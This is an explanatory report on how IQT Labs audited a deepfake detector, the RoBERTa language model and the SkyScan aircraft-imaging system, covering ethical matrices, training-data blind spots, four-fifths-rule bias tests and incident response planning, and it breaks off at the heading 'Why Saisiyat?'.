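# How IQT Labs audited AI systems: its method, findings and published guidance

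## What IQT Labs set out to do, and how it set up an audit

An AI audit is a time-limited examination of whether an AI tool does what its users think it does and what harm it could cause. Audits are one part of AI assurance, the wider work of gaining justified confidence in an AI system. Between 2021 and 2023 IQT Labs, a small research group in the United States, audited three AI systems and published a report on each.

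IQT Labs belonged to In-Q-Tel (IQT), which the CIA set up in 1999 as an independent, not-for-profit investment firm. IQT's *our history* lists more than a dozen US government partners today, along with the British and Australian intelligence communities. IQT's main business is taking small stakes in start-ups whose products those agencies might use, but IQT Labs concentrated on prototypes and proofs of concept, according to *A Practitioner's Perspective* (Chadda, 2023). *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a subsidiary that worked in the open on "proxy problems", which are public problems that resemble ones the agencies face. So the systems it audited were all openly available, and the intelligence analysts in the audits are imagined.

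### A framework made of questions

IQT Labs started its AI assurance work in the spring of 2021. Andrea Brennen, the designer who led it, explains in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that the group took on this work because published AI principles rarely give an auditor enough to act on. Her example is the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), or IC framework, which the group then used as its guide.

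The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released the IC framework on 23 July 2020 (ODNI, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework*, 2020). It is six pages long and has ten sections, on topics such as purpose, legal obligations, human judgement, bias, testing and periodic review. Each section is mostly a list of questions for the people who buy, build or use an AI system. In the section on purpose, they are to ask what false positives and false negatives (wrong alarms and misses) would do to the mission and to the people under analysis. The section on human judgement covers who the accountable person is and whether that person knows it, and the section on bias covers "how much and what kind of bias, if any," they will accept.

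The bias section covers only "undesired bias", which ODNI defines as bias that could undermine the validity of an analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. ODNI limits its concern in this way because intelligence agencies skew their data on purpose, for instance towards foreign targets and away from information about Americans. It does not name a test for undesired bias, or a level at which it becomes too much, in any of the ten sections.

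The omission is understandable, because the same six pages have to cover both basic office tasks and highly sensitive analysis, and any single threshold would be wrong for most of that range. Ben Huebner, then ODNI's head of civil liberties, told reporters that the framework "isn't a checklist" and "certainly doesn't answer every question" (C4ISRNET, *Intelligence community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence*, 2020). Still, somebody has to pick the test and the threshold in each case, and Chadda and colleagues warn that guidance on what to test, without guidance on how, invites superficial box-checking. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) report in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a manual for turning high-level goals into practice, that organisations still struggle to integrate AI successfully and that useful techniques get lost in the mass of published work.

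### What past failures suggested

IQT Labs first studied how AI tools had failed, to decide what its audits should examine. In 2021 it worked with BNH.AI (later Luminos.Law), a Washington law firm that specialises in AI liability, to collect 169 failures that the news media had covered between 1988 and 2021. Brennen and Ashley report in *AI Assurance* that 95% were unintentional, meaning that nobody had attacked the system. Developers had skipped validation or unknowingly trained a model on skewed data, or users had read more into an output than it could support.

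The figure needs care because reporters choose what to cover. A crash or a discriminatory hiring tool attracts coverage, but the victim of a successful attack may never notice it or may not disclose it. Brennen and Ashley concede that the press learns of only a fraction of failures. Chadda and colleagues similarly write that incident databases favour the harms that are easiest to observe over the most important ones. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in NIST's workshop programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), that incidents in isolation offer little insight into how likely a failure is to recur.

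The sample holds about 160 accidents and eight or nine attacks. If the press were ten times as likely to report an accident as an attack, the true ratio would be roughly 160 to 85, and accidents would still be the larger group. So the study supports the modest conclusion IQT Labs drew from it, that an audit confined to clever attacks on models would miss a great deal, although an auditor can't use it to determine the real share of attacks.

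### The three audits

| Tool | What it does | Dates | Team | What IQT Labs examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeFinder | Predicts whether a video is a deepfake | July to September 2021 | Two staff, with BNH.AI's two founders advising | Detector models and training data, interface, software and cloud set-up, place in an analyst's work |
| RoBERTa | Language model that programmers build into other software | Under way in April 2022; report December 2022 | Six staff, with BNH.AI's founders advising on bias | Recognition of names from different languages, software for reaching the model, ethics of an assumed use |
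| SkyScan | Photographs aircraft and labels the images automatically | Finished by January 2023; report May 2023 | Six report authors | Hardware, machine-learning software, ethics of automatic labels, bias in data collection |

FakeFinder runs a video through six detector models built by outside teams and shows their combined predictions on one screen. Five of the six were the top performers in a competition that Facebook (now Meta) launched in 2019 and that drew more than 35,000 entries. IQT Labs added the user interface, the API and the cloud set-up.

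RoBERTa has no interface. Facebook released the model in 2019 as a more thoroughly trained version of Google's BERT, and it became very widely used. Chadda and colleagues counted about 27 million downloads of four variants in one month of 2023.

IQT Labs built SkyScan in-house. The system combines a camera with a radio receiver and uses the ADS-B signals that aircraft broadcast to label each photograph it takes, so that others can train image-recognition models on the labeled photographs.

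### Setting up an audit

Brennen and Ashley began by narrowing the IC framework. They had three months for FakeFinder, which they judged too short to answer every question rigorously, so they chose four of the ten sections: purpose, human judgement, bias and testing. The six they left out included the one on documentation, in which agencies are meant to check whether they have recorded the uses a system was and was not designed for. That choice looks a little unlucky, since one of the main findings, which the team reached by another route, was that users were not told FakeFinder had been trained on only one kind of deepfake.

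In the second step, Brennen and Ashley matched the chosen sections to four perspectives and examined a different part of the tool from each, which gave some protection against a bad choice of questions. For cybersecurity, they looked at the infrastructure and code; for bias, the detector models and training data; for user experience, how the screen presented results; and for ethics, how an analyst might fit the tool into a day's work. They found the documentation gap when they compared the interface with the training data.

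The audit team included Brennen, who specialises in human-centred design, and Ryan Ashley, who specialises in software security. Neither is a data scientist. They took legal advice from BNH.AI's founders, Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall, and consulted specialists in disinformation, AI policy and media ethics. For the RoBERTa audit, according to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*, the group added two data scientists, a software engineer experienced in quality assurance for large systems, and a data visualisation expert who had worked on code security. Brennen says they mixed backgrounds because data scientists tend to think well of models, and a team of people with similar backgrounds may agree too soon. She calls this "Model Groupthink". Burt complained that specialists working alone look up "the best metrics" for fairness and apply them without understanding the legal implications.

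Because a mixed team can still be complacent, IQT Labs also required its auditors to assume from the first day that the tool was full of risks and vulnerabilities, and that any AI tool could do real harm. For the user-experience work, they also assumed that all training data had limits and that the sales pitch would probably omit them.

This is a sensible way to direct effort, and it reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a tool is presumed sound until somebody complains. It also has a drawback that Brennen does not discuss. People who are sure a flaw exists will keep looking until they find one, and the longer they search, the less can be concluded about the whole tool from a single bad result. In the RoBERTa audit, the data scientists expected bias, were frustrated not to find it, and tested more than a dozen languages before finding one in which the model performed markedly worse.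 Readers need to know how many tests came before such a finding, and IQT Labs did publish that.

### Fixing a use

The last step in the set-up was to choose a use case, meaning a specific person using the tool for a specific task. Brennen and Ashley explain in a later *AI Assurance* post that the use case for FakeFinder was an intelligence analyst sifting through found videos, in a setting where a manipulated video would deserve extra scrutiny. Brennen's reason for this step is that risk depends on both the probability that something goes wrong and the consequences if it does, including what it takes to recover. Testers can measure the probability on a model alone, but the consequences depend on what someone is using it for.

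For example, a hypothetical detector might miss 10% of deepfakes and wrongly flag 5% of real videos. If it checked 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake, it would miss 2 fakes and raise 49 false alarms.

Suppose an analyst double-checks every flagged video. Each false alarm takes up half an hour, while each missed fake ends up in an assessment and takes 200 hours to trace and correct. In total, the false alarms take about 25 hours and the misses 400. Now suppose a website uses the same detector, with the same error rates, to delete flagged videos automatically. Each wrongful deletion takes 20 hours of appeals and repair, while a missed fake, usually a joke, takes up one hour. The false alarms now take 980 hours and the misses 2. The analyst should therefore accept many more false alarms to avoid one miss, and the website should do the opposite.

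Real harms are harder to quantify. Brennen describes what could follow if RoBERTa overlooked a name in a document, from lost trust in the tool to a wrong intelligence assessment, and nobody can measure those harms in hours. A total also doesn't show who is harmed, so the group examined ethics and bias separately.

The rule was harder to apply to RoBERTa. FakeFinder had a screen, a purpose and a likely user, but RoBERTa was a component that could be built into almost anything. Brennen said that judging its ethics "was like trying to evaluate the ethical implications of a hammer". So the team imagined a user, an analyst with a pile of documents who wants a list of everyone named in them, a task known as named entity recognition. IQT Labs' case study in cybersecurity says that, for the security work, Ashley had to choose which software people would probably use to reach the model, and settled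 on a popular notebook program called Jupyter. For the ethics work, Brennen says in *IQT Labs releases audit report of RoBERTa*, the team searched the AI Incident Database for earlier failures of language models and used them to work out possible harms.

These were reasonable substitutes, but every finding now depended on an assumption about how the model would be used. A result about names in documents applies to other software that picks out names, but is little help in judging a chatbot built on the same model. Brennen concluded that auditors can examine some properties of a model on its own, but cannot assess its risks from end to end without knowing its use. Brennen also concluded that the group would probably keep to complete tools and systems in future, and its next audit was of one such system, SkyScan. Not knowing the use was still a problem when Chadda and colleagues later automated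 the name test to compare many models. They left recommendations out of their report because they could not know what a reader wanted the model for.

### Auditing one's own tools, on a deadline

IQT Labs had built two of the three systems it audited. In FakeFinder's case this was deliberate, because Brennen and Ashley wanted internal auditing to become a normal part of the group's development work. It also let them interview the developers and gave them access to the whole system. Auditing their colleagues' work did not stop them from publishing embarrassing findings, including serious security holes and uneven error rates across racial groups. Burt praised the group for welcoming every piece of criticism, but IQT Labs was a client of his firm, which may have influenced his praise.

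Self-auditing can be a problem even when developers act in good faith. Chadda and colleagues, two of them from IQT Labs, observe that having a system's makers write the tests saves money, but that makers are also the people most biased towards its capabilities, and that outsiders may be better placed to see its limits. In the FakeFinder audit, the auditors and developers were different people with the same employer, which helps with the makers' bias but only partly provides an outsider's view.

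More recent proposals ask for more distance between auditors and developers. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) want every evaluation report to state who the auditors are, what they covered, how they worked, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed it. IQT Labs would do fairly well by this standard, since Brennen and Ashley disclosed their tie to FakeFinder's developers, their time limit and the sections they chose. It would do worse against *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in which Brundage and colleagues reserve the term for third-party work with deep access to non-public information. They set out four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception. IQT Labs had the necessary access when it audited FakeFinder and SkyScan, but it was not independent. Its audit of RoBERTa was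 independent but relied on what Facebook had released.

Carnegie Mellon researchers likewise insist on an outside assessor in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They tried their process on systems in two real organisations, a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing tool at a public agency. IQT Labs instead imagined an analyst, and that difference may matter as much as the assessor's independence.

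Time limits shaped the audits at least as much as ownership did. "We could literally spend an infinite amount of time on this," Brennen said. The group kept each audit to a few people, a few months and a few questions so that a company under pressure to release a product might conceivably copy it. FakeFinder took at most six person-months of staff time. A team of six would use three times that in the same period and still cover only a handful of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Ashley defends the compromise with a programmer's saying that half a solution that reaches half the people is better than a complete one that never leaves the lab. That is persuasive as long as the report makes clear what the audit left out.

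### After SkyScan

SkyScan appears to have been the last audit in the series. In 2023 Brennen summarized the experience in the *Five Key Lessons* post, which advises auditors to avoid groupthink, start from a use case, go beyond accuracy, check all the software around a model and look for limits that users cannot see. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, still presents the same three audits as her case studies, now under the heading of red-teaming. IQT's later publications in this area are about a system for reusing tests, role-play exercises, and responding when an AI system fails, the subject of a 2024 guidebook.

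The effort each audit required may be part of the explanation. Chadda and colleagues complain that each one took several months and covered a single system at one point in time, while developers were constantly releasing new variants.

It is unclear whether IQT Labs still exists under that name. IQT's *our mission* now mentions only an "in-house applied research and prototyping group", and Brennen's 2026 slides list her as IQT's senior vice president for applied research. That suggests the group continues under a plainer name, although NIST's workshop programme of the same year still places her at IQT Labs, with a job title she held in 2021. In May 2026 In-Q-Tel announced a narrower strategy of fewer, larger investments, and about a dozen of its roughly 180 staff were laid off or left, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026).

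## Finding possible harms and what users would misunderstand

Once Brennen and Ashley had settled on an intelligence analyst as FakeFinder's user, they had to work out whom the tool could harm. Neither had formal training in ethics, so they used a structured exercise called the ethical matrix, a table with a row for each group a tool might affect and columns for autonomy, well-being and justice. Participants try to fill every cell, including those where no harm comes to mind at first.

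Brennen and Ashley took the exercise from a 2020 book chapter by Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing company, and the philosopher Hanna Gunn. The idea is older and comes from bioethics. Western doctors commonly judge hard cases by four principles: avoid harm, do good, respect the patient's choices and be fair. The bioethicist Ben Mepham merged the first two into well-being, as *A Proposal for a UK Ethics Council for Animal Policy* recounts, and applied the three principles to everyone with a stake in a policy, including animals. At O'Neil's company, an audit starts with the question "For whom could this fail?" In a statement for the US Senate, O'Neil said the matrix is meant to widen the discussion beyond accuracy, efficiency and profit, which are often the deployer's priorities and may have little to do with other people's concerns.

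### Filling in the matrix for FakeFinder

The first version had six rows: the FakeFinder team, the outside developers of the detector models, future users (the imagined analysts), the people in the training videos, the people in videos users upload, and Facebook, which owned the training data and ran the competition. To fill the cells, Brennen and Ashley interviewed FakeFinder's developers about their design goals and the risks they had considered. They then tagged entries yellow if an issue needed more thought and red if they considered it a primary concern.

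Three entries, invented for this report, show how this works. The first concerns autonomy for the people in the training videos. They were paid actors who had agreed to this use of their likeness, but they may not have had an intelligence agency in mind when they signed up to help Facebook catch deepfakes. This entry might be yellow. The second concerns autonomy for analysts. FakeFinder returns a prediction without reasons, so an analyst has little basis for disagreeing with it. The third concerns justice for the people in uploaded videos. If the detectors make more mistakes on some faces than on others, viewers will wrongly disbelieve genuine footage of some people more often. The last two would probably be red, since they match the main risks that the auditors eventually reported.

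Brennen and Ashley then showed their matrix to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, and asked what was missing. None of the four had any connection to FakeFinder. Those conversations led to a second matrix, which focused on false positives and false negatives and added two groups, media consumers and video producers.

The new focus was an improvement, because the two errors can hurt the same person in different ways. If FakeFinder labels a real video fake, people may dismiss what someone in it truly said or suffered. If it labels a fake video real, they may blame the person shown for something that never happened. Even a correct verdict of "fake" can hurt a video's producer if the reader takes it to mean "malicious", since many people make deepfakes for harmless reasons such as satire.

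The auditors thought FakeFinder's main benefit was efficiency, because analysts can already check videos for manipulation by other means but cannot review every video. The main risks Brennen and Ashley identified were that users could not see what criteria FakeFinder applied and that its results might differ by the race or sex of the people on screen. They recommended making the criteria clearer in the interface, and fixing the biases their tests found before anyone used the tool in production.

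They also wanted any organisation that adopted FakeFinder to write a policy on how staff may use the results. At a minimum, it should acknowledge that nobody can say exactly which manipulations the tool will label as fake, that people make deepfakes for many reasons, and that the predictions are only probabilities. For that last reason, they suggested setting confidence thresholds in advance that predictions must meet before staff may act on them.

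Brennen and Ashley do not propose a threshold for flagging a video, but one can be calculated from the harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a video is fake, *M* the harm from missing a fake and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from flagging the video and *pM* from letting it through, so flagging is better whenever *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). In the earlier invented example, a false alarm wasted half an hour of the analyst's time and a miss wasted 200 hours, so the analyst should double-check any video with a probability above about 0.25%. For the website that deletes videos automatically, a false alarm wasted 20 hours and a miss wasted one hour, so the threshold is about 95%.

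This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 95 of every 100 videos with a score of 95% really are fake. The choice of threshold also affects how good a detector looks. *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* tested detectors on viral videos, and the measured share of fakes they caught varied widely depending on how the testers counted the intermediate label "Suspicious".

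### What the matrix leaves open

A red tag records somebody's judgement that a concern is serious, but there is no rule for turning a handful of red tags into a decision. *An Ethical Framework for the Use of Horses in Competitive Sport*, which adapts Mepham's matrix for equestrian sport, lists among its weaknesses that it offers no way to weigh one group's interests against another's and no definitive answer. Here, that weighing would mean deciding how many hours of analysts' time would make up for one genuine witness whom nobody believes. Brennen and Ashley's advice was reasonable, but two other people with the same table could have reached a different conclusion.

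A finished matrix also doesn't show whether a group is missing. *Mapping the ethical landscape of carbon capture and storage* reports that studies using the method choose their groups in different ways. In the FakeFinder audit, one round of outside review found two new groups, and another round might have found more. Neither list includes, for example, the officials who read the analyst's assessment and act on it.

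A row can also be too broad. In *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, O'Neil's company advises giving subgroups their own rows when their concerns differ. For example, lighter- and darker-skinned people might have different concerns about facial recognition. Brennen and Ashley put everyone in an uploaded video into one row, but they still identified a difference between people within that row as one of their two main risks.

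The answers also depend on whom the auditors ask. O'Neil's auditors talk directly to the people an algorithm could affect. Brennen and Ashley asked developers and experts, and do not report talking to a working analyst or to anyone whose video a detector had misjudged. That is forgivable for a prototype with imaginary users, but it would be a serious gap in an audit of a tool an agency was about to deploy.

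The matrix seems most useful for deciding what to measure. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the method, lists four steps, the last of which is to develop statistical tests and remedies for the key risks. Brennen and Ashley did roughly this when they took their concern about race and sex into the bias part of the audit.

For RoBERTa, which had no obvious list of groups, IQT Labs (2022) built the matrix from past failures it found in the AI Incident Database. Real cases show who was harmed and why, which helps when auditors can't picture a user. But an unfamiliar kind of model may fail in ways that no past case covers. An empty cell at least makes auditors think about harms that nobody has reported yet, so it makes sense to use both past cases and empty cells.

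For SkyScan, the auditors examined "the ethics of auto-labeled data", though the key finding that IQT Labs announced was about hardware. The ethical question was worth asking because when a radio signal supplies the label, a picture can be labeled without anyone looking at it. Anyone who later trains a model on the data inherits its errors, and no particular person feels responsible for them.

### A deepfake detector that had learned face swaps

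In the user-experience part of the audits, the team looked for places where users might take a result to mean more than it does, which is one common way harm begins. Brennen says the auditors first compare what a tool's makers claim for it with the data behind its models, looking for a mismatch. They then go through the interface as a first-time user would, to see whether that person would learn of the mismatch. She points out that busy people won't probe a model for blind spots themselves.

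FakeFinder's makers presented it as a deepfake detector. Five of its six models were trained on videos from Facebook's competition, and Brennen and Ashley came to believe that every "fake" among those videos was a face swap, in which software puts one person's face on another person's moving body. Facebook had not told the competitors this, and it scored their models on a separate test set that also contained other manipulations, including "cheapfakes" made with simple tricks such as altering the frame rate. Brennen and Ashley suspected that the organisers wanted to see how well the models detected kinds of fake that were not in the training data.

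The auditors could not say which other fakes FakeFinder would catch, because they did not know what Facebook had counted as fake in the test set. A model could have earned the same overall score by catching nearly every face swap and little else, or by being fairly good at catching several kinds of fake.

Later accounts make stronger claims. Brennen wrote in 2023 that many models from the competition "failed to find other kinds of deepfakes", but gave no figures, and IQT Labs reported after the audit that FakeFinder could reliably identify only face swaps. The original, more cautious statement fits the published evidence better. It still needs qualifying, because Brennen and Ashley extend their conclusion to the sixth model, Boken, which came from a different competition and whose training data they don't describe.

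An analyst who doesn't know that FakeFinder learned from face swaps can be misled by its results. If someone has altered only a speaker's lips and FakeFinder finds nothing wrong, an analyst who thinks it is a general deepfake detector will be reassured. An analyst who knows how it was trained will treat the result as very weak evidence and check the video some other way.

Brennen and Ashley therefore objected to the narrow training only because neither the documentation nor the interface mentioned it. Brennen later wrote that the limitation would not have been a concern if IQT Labs had advertised the tool as a face-swap detector. The omission is easy to explain, because Facebook withheld the detail from the competitors, many of whom probably never noticed, and FakeFinder's developers then adopted the winning models.

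A general disclaimer would not have been enough. The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* is a public platform that offers many detection methods. Its operators warn that these are research prototypes and that users should interpret the outputs with caution. That is more than FakeFinder's users got, but it doesn't tell the platform's users which results to doubt.

FakeFinder's detectors date from 2019 and 2020, and newer public tools have similar blind spots. For *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026), Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues gave three free AI detectors 150 images, 90 of them fake. The detectors recognised 92% to 93% of the real images but missed between 30% and 52% of the fakes. They caught 70% to 90% of the face swaps, but all three missed every image from HeyGen, a commercial service that generates avatars. The test included only ten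 images of each of these two kinds, so a detector's true catch rate for HeyGen could be as high as about a quarter, which would still be poor.

A professional investigator who could only zoom in classified 94% of the same images correctly. One investigator can't represent all analysts, and the test used still images rather than video. Rettinger and colleagues also found that the detectors' confidence scores could remain high even when they missed a fake. This bears directly on IQT Labs' usage policy, because no threshold will filter out such errors. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights group that works with video, counts generalisation, fairness and transparency among the persistent weaknesses of detection tools, and proposes that evaluators look at such qualities as well as technical performance.

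### Rehearsing a failure

IQT and Luminos.Law also turned the FakeFinder findings into a role-play exercise called Deepfake Incident Response. After IQT tried it with groups from the Intelligence Community, the National Defense University's College of Information and Cyberspace ran it in September 2023 with students who were mid-career officers and officials. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes that session. Its first author is Brennen of IQT Labs, whose name is spelled "Brennan" in the paper.

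The players form an AI incident response team at a US intelligence agency: a data scientist, a senior analyst, a foreign liaison officer, the deputy director, and one person each for legal and privacy matters, communications, and information security. They begin with a report that a fictional FakeFinder performs badly, after analysts have already used it to judge a video with grave political implications. A moderator leads the discussion and introduces plot twists that raise the stakes. The session at the university lasted over 90 minutes, but Brennen now advertises the format as taking 60.

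Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer with 20 years' experience, played the senior analyst. She wanted to give people time to verify FakeFinder's result and to keep the agency's confidence in the video at medium or low until then. She also wanted everyone to see the problem as a tool failure rather than an intelligence failure, which brought her into conflict with the data scientist. Then the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was imminent, which made waiting dangerous too. After a heated argument about how to word their confidence, the group went ahead with the intelligence. They were wrong, and the President's senior adviser sharply rebuked them.

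With an agreed threshold, the players might have avoided part of that argument, but they still would not have known whether to trust the score. Pagano-Wallace concluded that intelligence staff need to understand how developers build their tools, and that assessments need clear caveats whether they come from people or from AI. She also thought the players had decided slowly because they barely knew one another.

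Commander Hermie Mendoza, the deputy director, put openness ahead of finding someone to blame because she thought assigning blame would take effort away from supporting senior decision-makers. She worried more that people come to trust a machine's results through repeated use and carry its errors into other decisions. She thought this makes it hard for an agency that relies heavily on a tool to confront a failure.

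Both officers co-wrote the article, and Brennan and colleagues do not report measuring whether anyone made better decisions afterwards. The designers of a fictional crisis also decide what is true in it, so the group's mistake does not show how often real teams would make it. The accounts are better evidence of how quickly a technical fault can become a dispute about responsibility.

### Planning for the next failure

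A real agency would also have to decide what to do with the tool while it investigated. IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2024) covers this problem, and Brennen presented its recommendations at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. She said it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong, so every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment that sets out what to do with it in the meantime. A plan for FakeFinder might let analysts keep using it to pick out suspicious videos but require a person to check every video it passed as real.

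Alongside the three audits, Brennen used the study of 169 failures to argue that organisations should prepare for more than attacks. The guidebook is meant to connect ordinary incident response, which developed for information security, with the ways AI systems fail. The face-swap problem shows why this is needed, since it involved neither an intruder nor broken code.

Brennen defines an AI incident broadly, as any event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, directly or indirectly. If FakeFinder classified a fake as real and a colleague caught the mistake in time, that would count. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, NIST's opening presentation, list the guidebook among existing resources but divide incidents into attacks on AI and harm from its misuse or malfunction. Their working definition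 of the second kind requires that harm has already happened. Brennen's definition would give an agency more cases to investigate, including near misses it could learn from.

She lists nine topics for an incident-response policy. Four are who takes part, who makes decisions, who is accountable and who will revise the procedures. The others are how to triage incidents, how to reproduce and verify them, when to keep watching and when to step in, how to preserve the affected systems and data, and what to tell others during and after an incident. None is about noticing a failure. In the exercise, the allegation comes from a character who has run his own videos through FakeFinder.

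## Testing for bias, and making the test reusable

FakeFinder's auditors suspected from their ethical matrix that the tool might work worse on some faces than on others. They also had evidence from researchers at Facebook, who reported in April 2021 that the five winning detectors from the company's competition performed worse on some groups, such as people with darker skin. But Brennen and Ashley were unsure how best to measure the bias or how much of it was unacceptable, so they asked BNH.AI, a law firm. Its founders proposed a method based on US anti-discrimination law, and the firm ran the tests.

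That law covers groups defined by traits such as race and sex, which lawyers call protected classes. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rough guide for employment cases. If one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally take this as evidence of "adverse impact". BNH.AI applied the same threshold to deepfake detectors.

Brennen and Ashley write that the firm looked to case law for thresholds of "disparate treatment", but the correct term is "disparate impact". Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or sex. It usually requires proof of intent, and nobody suggested that the detectors' developers meant to discriminate. The four-fifths rule concerns disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral burdens one group more than another, regardless of intent.

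### Three tests on two detectors

The team tested two of FakeFinder's six detector models, Selimsef and NTech, on a small part of the preview version of Facebook's dataset. They labelled the people in these videos by hand, judging by appearance, as East Asian, South Asian, Black or White, and as female or male. Brennen and Ashley concede that the subjects might describe themselves differently, and that ideally a more diverse group would have helped with the labelling.

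The auditors found no precedent for deciding whether to classify a face swap by the race and sex of the face or of the body. So they tested Selimsef four times, by face and by body, on both training and test data. Results were similar for faces and bodies, and the auditors used only faces for NTech.

The measure closest to employment law was the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = (share of the protected group's videos flagged as fake) ÷ (share of the control group's videos flagged as fake)

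BNH.AI used White people as the control group for race and men as the control group for sex, and looked for a ratio above 0.8. The firm also examined differential validity by breaking down the detectors' performance, including false positives and false negatives, by group. It then ran t-tests on the scores the detectors gave to fakes they had caught. A t-test shows whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would easily produce. BNH.AI used the common 5% level, at which one test in 20 will show a difference when none exists.

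| Test | Selimsef | NTech |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | South Asian-to-White ratio below 0.8 | South Asian-to-White ratio below 0.8 |
| Differential validity | More errors for protected racial groups than for White people, and for men than for women | More errors for protected groups than for White people; the East Asian false positive rate was 644% of the White rate |
| t-tests | Acceptable | Acceptable on training data; on test data, scores differed by 10.67% between White and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women |

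Brennen and Ashley suspect that the South Asian ratios failed because the dataset had too few examples, which is plausible. Suppose a detector flags half of all videos, whoever is in them. In a group of ten videos, it will by chance flag three or fewer about one time in six, which gives a ratio of 0.6 or less. The second failure adds little evidence of bias, since both detectors were probably tested on the same few people.

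The East Asian figure is more worrying, although it could also depend on a few videos. No rate can exceed 100%, so the White false positive rate must have been below 16%, and it may have been much lower. With a control group rate that low, a few extra false alarms can change the ratio a lot.

The t-tests can't settle the matter because they covered only fakes that the detectors had caught, so they give no information about false alarms. Brennen and Ashley also warn that statistical significance depends on sample size, so a large gap can look like chance when there are few videos.

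### How a biased detector can pass

The adverse impact ratio has a more basic weakness, illustrated here with invented counts. Each group has 100 real and 100 fake videos.

| | Control group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos wrongly flagged | 2 | 13 |
| Fake videos caught | 80 | 75 |
| Total flagged, out of 200 | 82 (41%) | 88 (44%) |

The ratio is 44 ÷ 41, or 1.07, which is above 0.8. Yet false alarms are 6.5 times as common in the protected group, and the detector also misses more of that group's fakes. The ratio doesn't reflect these differences because it combines correct and false flags, so the extra false alarms offset the missed fakes.

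A detector that makes no mistakes can still fail the test if one group has a larger share of fake videos than another. For example, if half of one group's videos were fake but only 35% of another's, its ratio would be 0.7. It was therefore important that BNH.AI checked the dataset first. It found that real and fake videos seemed to be randomly distributed within each group.

The 0.8 threshold also catches only ratios that are too low. The four-fifths rule was written for something people want, such as a job. BNH.AI's version makes sense for fakes, since a group whose fakes go undetected is less protected from impersonation. But people are worse off when a detector flags their real videos, so an auditor should also worry about a ratio far above 1.

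The error rates are therefore more informative about who might be harmed, although Brennen and Ashley describe them as largely untested in litigation or regulation. To reduce the bias, they suggested changing the loss function (the measure of error that a model learns to minimise), and recommended repeating the tests regularly while the tool was in use. They also wanted tests of the other four models. These tests matter because users see the models' combined prediction, in which the biases might cancel out or add up.

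### Is the legal threshold a good one?

Watkins, McKenna and Chen object to this kind of borrowing in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022). They argue that AI researchers have taken one part of discrimination law out of context and built it into fairness software as if it were the whole legal test. In an employment case, an employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can still try to show that the job requires the practice. The federal guidelines also allow smaller gaps, with ratios above 0.8, to count if they are significant both statistically and practically.

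Brennen and Ashley say they borrowed established standards from fields such as housing and lending because those for AI were vague or nonexistent. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and using an outside threshold at least stops auditors from choosing one that suits their results.

Two of the RoBERTa auditors, Calix and Ben-Joseph, defend the four-fifths rule differently in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*. They complain that some researchers report bias when the differences fall within a model's margin of error. They wanted a stricter criterion and thought the rule "fit the bill perfectly".

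The complaint is fair, but the remedy is flawed because the size of a gap doesn't by itself show how sure anyone can be that it exists. A 5% gap may be certain in a test with thousands of names, while a 40% gap may be luck in a test with ten videos. Auditors can calculate the margin of error, but they still have to decide how large a real gap they will accept, which depends on how the system will be used.

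### Changing the names in novels

The auditors imagined an analyst using RoBERTa to find names in documents. For this analyst, the model would be biased if it reliably found common English names but overlooked Russian or Arabic ones. The auditors measured recall, the share of names in a text that the model finds. They divided the recall for each language's names by the recall for English names and applied the four-fifths rule to the result.

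They used 13 novels in English, including *Dracula* and *The Great Gatsby*, with the mentions of characters already marked. They replaced these names at random with names from one language at a time and ran the model on each version. In IQT Labs' example, the heroine of *Anne of Green Gables* might become Ольга in the Russian run. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any change in recall had to come from the names. The model was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa that Facebook had trained on about 2.5 terabytes of text in roughly 100 languages.

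This is a neat design, but it may overstate the model's performance. A name in Cyrillic letters stands out in an English sentence and may be easier to spot there than in a Russian one. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that labeled every unfamiliar word a name would get a perfect score.

No widely spoken language crossed the threshold, nor did smaller ones such as Icelandic. The only failure was Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in northern Taiwan and was absent from the training data.

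"No bias" here means no gap as large as 20%. A model that found 95% of English names could find as few as 76% of another language's names and still pass. It would then miss 24% of those names, almost five times the 5% it misses in English. The better the model is with English names, the larger this multiple can be. Calix and Ben-Joseph saw many smaller variations, and an analyst looking for people with Arabic names would want to know about them.

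### Why Saisiyat?

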